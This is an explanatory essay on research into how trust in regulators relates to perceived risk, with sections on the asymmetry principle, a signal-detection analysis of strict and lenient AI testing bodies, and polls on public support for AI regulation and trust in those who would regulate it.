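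The Nevada figure is so much higher partly for a technical reason. Survey answers contain random error, which weakens raw correlations, and a structural model corrects for it. If the trust and risk scales each had a reliability of 0.7, for example, a true correlation of −0.82 would show up in the raw scores as

$$-0.82 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7} \approx -0.57.$$

That is still nearly twice Sjöberg's figure. The rest of the difference may come from the topic. The repository was a single, bitterly disputed local project, and the trust questions were about the department's handling of it. Someone who strongly opposed the repository had good reason to report both low trust and high risk.

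The strength of the link also seems to vary between countries. *Risk Policy* (Viklund, 2003), a thesis that Sjöberg supervised, used surveys from Sweden, France, Spain and the UK to test whether trust was as important as most risk researchers assumed. Trust predicted perceived risk in all four countries, weakly in France and Spain and moderately in Sweden and the UK. Much of the variation in perceived risk remained unexplained.

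Sjöberg argues that people worry about technology largely because they think there are clear limits to what science and experts know. In his surveys, members of the public and politicians believed that technology has many unknown effects. This belief was strongly related to how much risk they saw, and it explained more than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, seemed to think that little in their field was still unknown.

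Someone may think that a regulator is honest and competent and still fear a technology because they believe that nobody yet knows what it will do. Reassurance from the regulator won't help much, since they already believe that it is truthfully reporting what it knows. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) again criticised the usual emphasis on trust as incomplete and identified another missing factor, the feeling that a technology tampers with nature.

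Trust may matter more than a weak average correlation suggests. A weak average can hide strong links for particular hazards, and Pauer and colleagues found that the correlation varied considerably from one hazard to another. Trust may also work partly through beliefs about unknown effects, because someone who distrusts scientists may suspect them of having missed something. If so, an analysis that treats trust and unknown effects as rival explanations will underestimate the effect of trust.

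### Does trust matter more when people know less?

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that trust in authorities affects how much risk people see in a hazard only when they don't know much about it. People who know a lot about a hazard can judge it for themselves, while others have to go by what the authorities seem to think.

In one study, 91 participants rated the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities, and their own knowledge of each hazard. Trust was strongly correlated with perceived risk and benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but not significantly correlated for hazards they knew well.

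The idea became influential, and it would be convenient for anyone interested in AI oversight. Few people know how to judge a frontier model, so trust in the bodies that test these models ought to matter a great deal. Unfortunately, the result did not hold up when Pauer and colleagues repeated the study. They used the original questions and all 25 original hazards, added eight more, and registered their main analysis in advance. With more than ten times as many participants, they found a small effect in the opposite direction:

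| How much people felt they knew | Change in perceived risk per standard deviation of trust |
|---|---|
| Little (one standard deviation below average) | −0.15 |
| An average amount | −0.16 |
| A lot (one standard deviation above average) | −0.18 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. The simplest reading is that trust was about equally important however much people thought they knew. The pattern was the same when the researchers used only the original hazards and the original statistical method.

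Pauer and colleagues suggest that the first result may have been a false positive from a small sample. They also consider that circumstances may have changed since 2000, when people who felt ignorant about pesticides had few sources besides the authorities. Today people can look pesticides up and form their own view, perhaps with too much confidence.

They then looked for another explanation in the same data. Trust was slightly more closely tied to perceived risk when people felt they had too little personal control over a hazard (−0.13, against −0.10 for people who felt they had more). The difference appeared mainly for hazards that people often encountered in their own lives. It makes sense that people who can't protect themselves pay more attention to whoever is supposed to protect them. But the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and the effect is again very small.

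### Does attitude drive trust?

So far I have described trust as influencing perceived risk, as most of these researchers do, but a correlation doesn't show this. A man who dislikes the whole idea of GM food will probably say that it is risky and has no benefits, and he is unlikely to praise the regulators who allowed it. All three answers may express the same dislike.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two possibilities. In what they call the causal chain account, trust comes first:

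$$\text{trust} \rightarrow \text{perceived risk and benefit} \rightarrow \text{acceptance}$$

In the associationist view, a general attitude to the technology comes first and colours everything else:

$$\text{general attitude} \rightarrow \text{trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit}$$

If the causal chain account is right, a regulator that wins more trust will make people less worried. On the associationist view it won't, because trust and worry both reflect how people already feel about the technology.

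A little arithmetic shows how easily a general attitude could produce the usual findings. Suppose that trust has a correlation of 0.6 with people's attitude to a technology, that perceived risk has a correlation of −0.5 with it, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between trust and perceived risk will then be

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.3.$$

This is the size that Sjöberg reports, and in this example trust has no effect on perceived risk at all.

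In principle, a survey can help by comparing people who have the same general attitude. Among them, trust should still be correlated with perceived risk if it affects perceived risk, but not if the associationist view is right. In practice, surveys measure attitudes imperfectly, so some correlation will usually remain in either case.

A structural model that fits well doesn't show that trust lowers perceived risk either. In a simple chain from trust to perceived risk to opposition, the correlation between trust and opposition equals the product of the other two correlations. The same is true if the chain runs backwards, so that opposing a project leads people to see more risk in it and therefore to distrust whoever is in charge. Leaving aside the other variables in the Nevada model, its finding that trust had no direct effect on opposition fits both directions equally well. The Nevada researchers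 also measured perceived risk partly by how negative people's first image of the repository was, which seems close to measuring a general attitude.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich also found that people who saw more risk in a hazard saw less benefit in it, and that this correlation shrank after controlling for trust. This is consistent with the causal chain, in which trust shapes both judgements, but also with trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit all reflecting a general feeling about the hazard.

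Poortinga and Pidgeon examined three sets of survey data on British attitudes to GM food and concluded, in line with the associationist view, that trust in regulation was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food rather than a cause of it. How good or bad people felt about GM food accounted for a large part of the links between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability. Eiser, Miles and Frewer had raised the same possibility in *Trust, Perceived Risk, and Attitudes Toward Food Technologies* (2002). Poortinga and Pidgeon's results make the associationist view more plausible for GM food, but they can't prove the direction of influence because they also come from surveys.

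Better evidence would come from experiments that change people's trust in a regulator, but not the technology, and measure whether perceived risk changes. Repeated surveys of the same people can also help by showing whether trust predicts later changes in perceived risk among those who started with the same attitude.

### Experiments and the Fukushima accident

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, ran an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. They first recorded participants' attitudes to genetic modification in food production. They then gave participants information about GM beer or yoghurt, or more general and balanced information, and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Afterwards they measured perceived risk, perceived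 benefit and trust in the source.

The information in the leaflet had little effect on people's attitudes to GM food, and who seemed to have provided it made little difference. But people's existing attitudes appeared to drive how much they trusted the source. Those who opposed GM food tended to doubt the motives of whoever had sent the leaflet.

This is good evidence that attitudes can shape trust, but weaker evidence that trust never shapes perceived risk. Attitudes barely changed in the experiment, so there was little change for trust to explain. The experiment also dealt with trust in a source of information, and people might discount a regulator's leaflets but still feel safer because they expect its inspectors to catch a dangerous product.

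In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland by post in autumn 2010, before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. They repeated the survey just after the accident and again in October 2011, and 463 people took part all three times. Acceptance of nuclear power fell after the accident.

In a separate analysis that year, Visschers and Siegrist found that people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the accident predicted how they responded to the risk afterwards. This favours the causal chain, because the accident can't have caused the trust people already had in autumn 2010. But it doesn't rule out the associationist view, since people who already liked nuclear power may have been both more trusting before the accident and less alarmed after it.

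The Swiss data also suggest that acceptance of nuclear power fell more because people saw less benefit in it than because they saw more risk, as Bearth and Siegrist (2022) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*. Politicians were promising that clean and cheap alternatives could soon replace nuclear power, and people saw little point in keeping a risky source of energy if safer ones were available. Bearth and Siegrist also think it plausible that the accident reduced trust in the operators and regulators of nuclear plants. So trust may soften people's reaction to an accident, and the accident may then reduce their trust.

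The COVID-19 pandemic produced a lot of newer data, mostly about behaviour rather than perceived risk. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as vaccine uptake and compliance with the rules. Vaccination was more closely related to trust in health authorities than to trust in the government, while the reverse was true for compliance. This fits Hardin's view that people trust a particular body to do a particular thing.

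Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research two decades after his study of gene technology. He concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of people, and that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. He called for more experiments to test whether trust influences attitudes to a technology or results from them. Pauer and colleagues' study is larger than almost all earlier ones, but it is another one-time survey, so it does not settle that question.

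### How far this applies to AI

AI was not among Pauer and colleagues' 33 hazards, and it differs from nuclear waste and GM food in ways that matter here.

Sjöberg's point about unknown effects probably applies even more strongly to AI. His nuclear waste experts thought they understood their subject, whereas AI researchers disagree openly about how dangerous AI is, and the UK's testing institute has admitted that it can't yet draw out everything a model can do. A member of the public who thinks nobody fully understands these systems therefore holds a view that experts share. Trusting the institute more would not give that person a reason to change their mind, and might even strengthen their belief.

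In Switzerland, perceived benefits counted for more than perceived risks after Fukushima, and the same may be true of AI. Many people use a chatbot every day and can see how it benefits them, whereas most never knowingly handle anything from a nuclear plant. If benefits do count for more, people may go on using AI whatever they think of the bodies that oversee it.

It is harder to tell whether people's trust in AI oversight bodies shapes their attitude to AI or follows from it. Most people have heard much more about AI than about the institutes that test it. When a pollster asks about an institute they don't know, they may well answer according to how they feel about AI in general, as the associationist view predicts. A well-known body with a long record might change people's minds about the technology, but few AI oversight bodies have existed for more than three years.

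The effect of trust also depends on what people expect from the body. The Department of Energy wanted to persuade Nevadans that the repository was safe, so trusting it meant worrying less. An AI testing institute exists partly to give warnings, so trusting it can mean worrying more, as with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. *The social amplification of risk framework: New perspectives* notes that distrust in experts can reduce perceived risk as well as increase it. For instance, people who distrusted health officials during the pandemic could dismiss their warnings about the virus.

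### Is lower perceived risk a success?

Much of this research began because nuclear engineers and toxicologists couldn't see why the public feared, respectively, an energy source that would help with climate change and tiny traces of chemicals. At first, many experts blamed these fears on ignorance and thought education would dispel them. Researchers now call this the knowledge deficit model and have largely abandoned it.

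Bearth and Siegrist argue that a "trust deficit model" has taken its place. On this view, the public still worries too much, but the cause is a lack of trust. They object to the model's assumptions that someone knows how much risk people ought to see and that this person or body is the right one for the public to trust.

They argue this using the social amplification of risk framework, which other researchers introduced in 1988 to describe how the media, institutions and conversation can strengthen or weaken the public reaction to a hazard. Saying that society has "amplified" a risk suggests that there was a correct level to begin with. Some hazards have a reasonable estimate of that level. Engineers have decades of accident records for cars, and someone who thinks that driving is safer than flying is wrong. But nobody has comparable records for an AI system that might help to build a biological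 weapon.

Fear of losing public trust can affect government decisions. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had been a strong advocate of nuclear power, but after Fukushima she said she was no longer willing to accept even its small remaining risk. Germany then sped up its plans to close its reactors. Bearth and Siegrist think German politicians changed their position partly because they feared losing the public's trust shortly before elections. Critics have called the decision irrational because Germany could have burned less coal if it had kept the reactors running. Whether or not the critics are right, a government that changes its policy to protect its standing gives the public no new information about the risk.

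An AI oversight body could misrepresent risk in either direction, by playing down a troubling test result to avoid alarming people or by exaggerating a minor one to look vigilant. Viklund treats public acceptance as desirable when a project's benefits exceed its costs, but also warns against blind trust, because people who trusted experts without question would accept every risky project. If an AI model is dangerous, a survey showing that the public has stopped worrying about it is a bad result.

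## How do people judge whether a regulator can be trusted?

People seem to judge a regulator mainly by whether it appears to share their goals and how well it has done its job so far. Psychologists have studied both cues, as well as how people react when a regulator gets something wrong. A cue is useful only if it would look different for a regulator that was incompetent or didn't care about the public, and some cues meet that standard much better than others.

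### Shared values and past performance

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) presents a model that uses shared values and past performance to explain why people cooperate with an authority, for instance by accepting a source of electromagnetic fields near their homes. In the model, a person compares the values that matter to her in the situation with those she attributes to the authority. If they match, she expects it to act as she would, which the paper calls social trust. Good past performance leads to confidence. Someone can easily have one without the other. For example, a mother might believe that a food agency cares about children as much as she does, but lack confidence in it because she remembers that it missed two contaminated batches of baby milk.

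The researchers tested the model in 2002 with a telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents aged 18 to 74. After minor changes, it fitted the answers very well, and people with more trust or more confidence were more willing to cooperate. But past performance mattered less than expected. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) point out in *Trust in motives, trust in competence* that its link to confidence was weak, and that confidence seemed to come partly from social trust. Siegrist and colleagues suggested that people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge how well anyone had managed them, so they relied on what they thought of the managers' motives.

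Earle and Siegrist later compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. For the familiar risk, past performance was more strongly linked to confidence, as this explanation predicts. The results for the unfamiliar risk did not quite match the Swiss pattern, and this time the link between confidence and cooperation was the weak one.

Most people are surely unfamiliar with AI evaluation. Hardly anyone could name a model that AISI judged correctly or incorrectly, so people who have a view of AISI probably base it on what they think its priorities are. This is only a guess, and a similar idea, that trust matters most for hazards people know little about, failed when Pauer and colleagues retested it.

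In two older studies of a nuclear waste agency, people's trust in the agency correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with how far they thought it shared their values. These correlations are high, but the value questionnaire asks whether the agency "acts as I would" and "supports my views", which is close to asking whether people trust it. People may also trust an agency first and then assume it shares their values. Twyman and colleagues used the same questionnaire for a much wider range of hazards and found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30. Judgements about motives can also follow from attitudes to the technology, as Frewer and colleagues found with GM food.

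People also infer motives from who employs someone. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* summarises a British survey from July 2002 in which 67% trusted university scientists on GM food but only 37% trusted government scientists. The survey also found that 63% trusted scientists working for environmental groups, although those groups have their own cause to promote. It is sensible to consider the employer, because an employer can affect what a scientist is free to publish, as METR's agreement with OpenAI showed, but it is no guide to whether the scientist is competent.

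### When values and accuracy pull apart

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of an agency's record from the effect of its values, because people who like its values may remember its record more favourably. Twyman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied an adviser's accuracy and values independently. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, students saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation, and then gave their own.

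One adviser was much more accurate than the other: its estimates varied around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5%, compared with 20% for the other adviser. During the first 16 activities, students saw the true figure after each answer, so they could learn whom to rely on. They got no feedback during the last 16. Each adviser also came with a photograph and a short text about its values, in which it responded to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", either the same way as the student or the opposite way.

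Students relied more on advisers who were accurate and on advisers who shared their values. The two effects did not interact, so there was no sign that students forgave a like-minded adviser's errors. They also preferred advisers of their own sex and age group.

This supports the two-route model, but it also suggests that people are not very good at using a track record. The researchers measured reliance by how close a student's answer came to each estimate, on a scale where 0.5 is halfway between them and 1 means copying the better adviser. The averages were 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Someone who wanted the most accurate blend of two independent and unbiased estimates would weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the better adviser a weight of

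$$\frac{1/5^2}{1/5^2 + 1/20^2} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94.$$

The students fell far short of this, though they had only sixteen rounds to learn from. They also gave extra weight to shared opinions about money and politics, which had nothing to do with who was right about scuba diving.

The students' ratings of how much they trusted the two advisers differed even less, at 0.57 and 0.55 on the same scale. If this is typical, polls may slightly understate how well people tell good advisers from bad ones. But nobody tells the public the right answer after each report on an AI model, so a testing institute's record is much harder to use than the advisers' records in this experiment.

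### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Most people learn about a regulator's record from news of single events, and bad news seems to count for more than good news. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) gave the best-known evidence for the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In the survey (archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*; Slovic, 1998), people read 45 pieces of news about an imaginary nuclear power plant, including one item about good record-keeping and another about poor record-keeping. They said how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers if it were the only thing they had heard.

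Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis of all the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. The good news with the largest effect was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

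Part of Slovic's explanation was that bad events are easier to see. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, but it is hard to count the good events in a day of safe operation. People may also pay more attention to bad news, and the media may report more of it.

Later studies found conditions under which the asymmetry shrinks or reverses. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, separated news of single events, such as an accident, from news of policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They first sorted Slovic's items this way, then wrote a clearer set of their own. The table shows the average size of the change in trust, whether up or down, for the nuclear industry.

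| News | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, single events (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's items, policies (maximum 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items, single events (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New items, policies (maximum 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 |

With the new items, good policies changed trust almost exactly as much as bad ones. This makes sense because a policy covers many occasions, so it is better evidence of how a place is run than a single good event. White and Eiser also studied the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably than nuclear power, and found that good policies changed trust more than bad ones did.

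Existing attitudes explain some of the asymmetry too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about GM food, which most of the public opposed. People with clear views interpreted news in line with them, so bad news confirmed what opponents already thought. Among people with no strong view, however, bad news still had more effect than good. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, had also found that good news about nuclear plants had more effect on people who already trusted the managers, while those who didn't found bad news more informative.

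Even a real disaster may change minds less than the asymmetry principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, then surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

Outside the nuclear industry, evidence for the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to lose than to gain, is mixed. White, Cohrs and Göritz (2011), in *Dynamics of Trust in Medical Decision Making*, gave 1,162 people imaginary cases of cancer diagnosis and found that correct diagnoses raised trust in the doctor as much as wrong ones lowered it. But Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work and got results consistent with the principle. The asymmetry may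 affect AI oversight bodies quite strongly, since few people have a settled view of them and a single accident makes a better news story than a sound testing policy.

Giving more weight to bad news than to good news can be rational. Suppose honest agencies have a 1% chance of falsifying a record in any year and dishonest ones have a 20% chance. A dishonest agency is then 20 times as likely as an honest one to falsify a record in a given year, while an honest agency is only about 1.24 times (0.99/0.80) as likely as a dishonest one to have a clean year. It would take about 14 clean years to cancel out one falsified record.

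This reasoning assumes that people hear about every case of falsified records, but they may hear only about the failures that an agency admits. AISI told the public about its testing accident in August 2026. An institute that kept the same kind of accident secret would have lost no trust over it.

### Critical trust

People can rely on a regulator and doubt it at the same time. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) studied how people in Britain saw government regulation in five areas of risk. They used principal-component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in people's answers, and found two. The first, general trust, covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The second was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies.

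Someone with a lot of general trust and little scepticism trusts the regulator fully, while someone with little general trust and a lot of scepticism distrusts it deeply. Critical trust combines reliance with a good deal of scepticism. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007) later developed this idea into a conceptual model in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*. A person can have critical trust in a bad regulator, so the concept differs slightly from what Stoker and colleagues call sceptical trust, which applies only when the institution deserves to be trusted.

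Poortinga and Pidgeon argue that critical but involved citizens may often serve a society better than fully trusting ones. Scepticism was common in Britain at the time. In a July 2002 survey covering five areas of risk, 52% said the government distorted the facts about GM food in its own favour, and 59% said so about radioactive waste. No more than 10% thought it provided all the relevant information on either subject.

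Scepticism about experts is a good guide when it comes from checking their work. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* retells the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land received fallout from Chernobyl. Government scientists failed to predict how the contamination would develop, which cost the farmers dearly. The scientists also didn't understand how sheep behave, so they made elementary mistakes in their experiments that the farmers, who knew sheep, could see for themselves. Very few people could spot experts' mistakes about an AI model in the same way.

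Taylor-Gooby also found that scepticism undermined trust among more privileged people, while among working-class and less educated people, the more sceptical were also more trusting. One would not expect this if critical trust were a habit of the well educated.

But scepticism can also be indiscriminate, and doubting every agency equally doesn't help people decide which one to rely on. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people saw the government in a very similar way across all five areas of risk. It seems more likely that many people were giving their opinion of the government in general than that it handled all five equally well.

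### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory offers a more precise way to think about a regulator's record. It grew out of experiments on the limits of perception, in which, for example, a participant sits in a dark room and says whether a very faint light has come on. Eiser and White argue that people judge regulators in much the same way, by noticing which kinds of correct and incorrect decision they make. For a body that tests AI models, there are four possibilities:

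| | The body raises an alarm | The body raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
| The model is safe | False alarm | All clear |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of dangerous models that the body flags. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe models that it flags. Neither rate means much by itself, since a body that flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

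Suppose that testing gives each model a score for how worrying it looks. Dangerous models score higher on average, but the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap, so the body has to choose a threshold and flag everything above it. Discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average safe model and the average dangerous one, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve of the same width, then

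$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Better tests and better staff increase *d′*.

Bias is a separate quantity that depends on where the body puts its threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A bias of zero means the threshold is exactly halfway between the two averages. A positive bias means the body is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative bias means it is quick to raise one. Moving the threshold changes the bias but not *d′*.

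### Two equally able regulators

Imagine a strict regulator with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, and a lenient one with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. They are almost equally good at telling dangerous models from safe ones:

$$d'_{\text{strict}} = 1.282 - (-1.282) \approx 2.56$$

$$d'_{\text{lenient}} = 0.524 - (-2.054) \approx 2.58$$

They differ in bias, which is 0 for the strict regulator and about 0.76 for the lenient one. Here is what would happen on average if each tested 1,000 models, 50 of which were dangerous:

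| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 15 |
| Safe models flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 34 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 65% |

The lenient regulator makes far fewer mistakes in total, but it lets through three times as many dangerous models. The strict regulator has 10 fewer misses and 76 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm delays a chatbot by a month and a miss helps someone make a biological weapon, most people would put the ratio much higher.

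The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, and $C_M$ and $C_F$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the strict regulator is better when

$$0.20\,p\,C_M > 0.08\,(1-p)\,C_F.$$

If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss has to be about 400 times as bad as a false alarm to justify preferring the stricter regulator. People could reasonably prefer the lenient regulator if the fault were both rare and minor, such as an app occasionally mistranslating a menu.

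Value similarity is relevant here because how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided is a question of priorities, which technical skill cannot settle. A developer bears the burden of false alarms and may escape much of the harm from a miss, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient regulator. A citizen who wants to know whether an institute has the right bias should therefore ask whether it weighs false alarms against misses as she would, which is much stronger evidence than whether its director shares her views on money.

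The public would find it hard to tell the two regulators apart by watching them. Suppose each has tested ten dangerous models and the public eventually learns which ones it missed. About one time in five, the lenient regulator will, by luck, have missed no more than the strict one. And if a developer withdraws a model because of an alarm, the public may never find out whether the alarm was correct.

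### How people react to mistakes

*Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) used these four outcomes in two experiments on how people's trust changes after a single decision. In one experiment, about a nuclear power plant, participants rated an open and a secretive version of each outcome, eight events in all. In the open false alarm, the managers shut down the plant and warned local residents of an incident, but the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system.

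In the nuclear experiment, correct decisions did not do significantly more for trust than mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to. Caution mattered much more than correctness. The cautious decisions, hits and false alarms, raised trust slightly on average, while misses and all-clears lowered it. Openness also helped, and an open false alarm raised trust more than an open hit. The only large fall in trust followed a miss that the managers kept secret.

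This reaction is reasonable, because one false alarm does little harm and suggests that the managers are cautious and willing to speak up. But a bad regulator can easily imitate caution, because raising more alarms takes no skill. A body that flagged models at random would produce plenty of false alarms. If the public rewarded every false alarm, the body would have little reason to improve its tests.

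Participants also judged each event in isolation. Eiser and White mention the boy who cried wolf, but leave the question of how many false alarms people would tolerate to later research. In the example, two thirds of the strict regulator's alarms are false, so people might approve of the first few false alarms and then stop listening.

Trust in one decision-maker can also affect trust in others. When a doctor in one of the experiments wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants also lost trust in doctors in general, though less than they lost in that doctor. If the same happens in AI, people could trust AISI less after METR missed a serious danger in a model, even if AISI had never tested that model. How fair that would be depends on how much the two rely on the same methods.

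White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies by two research teams. People's judgements of a manager's bias, openness and ability to tell danger from safety explained 43% of the variation in trust on average, and all three mattered. But four of the studies were surveys, so part of that figure may reflect a general liking or dislike of the managers that influenced every answer.

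### Ideology and partisanship

People with different politics can draw opposite conclusions from the same mistake. In *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007) asked 1,153 people about imaginary cases in which a police officer must decide whether to shoot a suspected terrorist. They also measured right-wing authoritarianism, a psychological trait they used as a sign of wanting a tough line on terrorism. People who scored high still expressed trust in the police after officers had shot an unarmed suspect by mistake. Those who scored low did not lose trust when the police failed to stop a minor attack, even though civilians died.

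In signal detection terms, these groups disagree about bias. One prefers false alarms and the other misses, and each is more forgiving of the mistake it minds less. This is reasonable up to a point, but shooting an unarmed suspect is still a mistake, and people who never count such shootings against the police will be slow to notice if police judgement gets worse.

The study did not measure support for political parties, but partisanship could work in a similar way. Parties differ in how much economic cost they will accept for safety, so knowing which party controls an agency can be useful evidence of its bias, but it is very poor evidence of its ability. After an election, supporters of the winning party may start to trust an agency and supporters of the losing party may stop, although the same staff are running the same tests. CAISSI's name echoes the Trump administration's preferred term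 for AI, and a voter may take that as a sign of whose priorities it will follow, but the name is not evidence of how well CAISSI can measure a model's hacking ability.

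## How far do people trust those who would oversee AI?

Most people want AI to be regulated, but many of them don't trust their government to do it, and few know anything about the bodies that already test AI models. A person can want regulation without trusting the likely regulator, and can trust regulators in general without having heard of AISI, so it helps to consider these findings separately, which accounts of public opinion often fail to do.

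### Demand for regulation

Large majorities of Americans support AI regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more.

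British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society and favours binding rules, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important, while only 1% thought it was not at all important. Mandatory safety testing had the support of 82%.

Wanting regulation doesn't seem to depend on trusting the government. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025, and asked how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was strong in every country. People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more supportive, but trust in government made no significant difference.

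Doubts about existing rules may lead people to want more of them. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), one of the best predictors of support for legal requirements for AI was whether people thought current EU regulation was adequate. Political ideology mattered mainly through that judgement.

"Independent" also means different things in different polls. Navigator's respondents could choose experts "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry". Quinnipiac's question about independent standards, as reported, didn't say whom the standards should be independent of. AISI is independent of AI companies but is part of a government department, so it would meet only one of Navigator's two conditions.

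### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (33%). AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the entities on the list.

These answers show which options people prefer, but not how much they trust each one. Someone who trusts experts only slightly more than companies would give the same answer as someone who trusts experts completely. The two most popular options were also hypothetical. The proposed agency doesn't exist, and no group of outside experts has the power to regulate AI in the US, so people were free to imagine good versions of both.

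People trust politicians less. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. But "handling AI" could mean protecting jobs or competing with China, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people would trust an agency that tests models.

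Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) comes closer. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table shows the share with little or no confidence.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |
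| All adults | 62% | 67% |

The total rose by only five points because the parties moved in opposite directions after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025. The switch had already happened by March 2025, when 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to an earlier Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026). The new administration had been in office for only two months and had little record to judge, so many people were probably answering according to who was in power.

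YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in Britain between 27 November and 19 December 2025 for *UK Compass*, a report by the research group Diffusion that also advises campaigners on how to argue for regulation. The survey found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% must have given both answers (85 + 80 − 100).

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, which may be one reason for the distrust. Political scientists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. People can worry about capture without believing that it has happened, so the 84% figure doesn't show that they think any existing body has been captured.

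### Comparing countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their country's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust and 32% did not. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that in the same survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to do so and 47% did not. In India, 89% had at least some trust, including 71% who had a lot.

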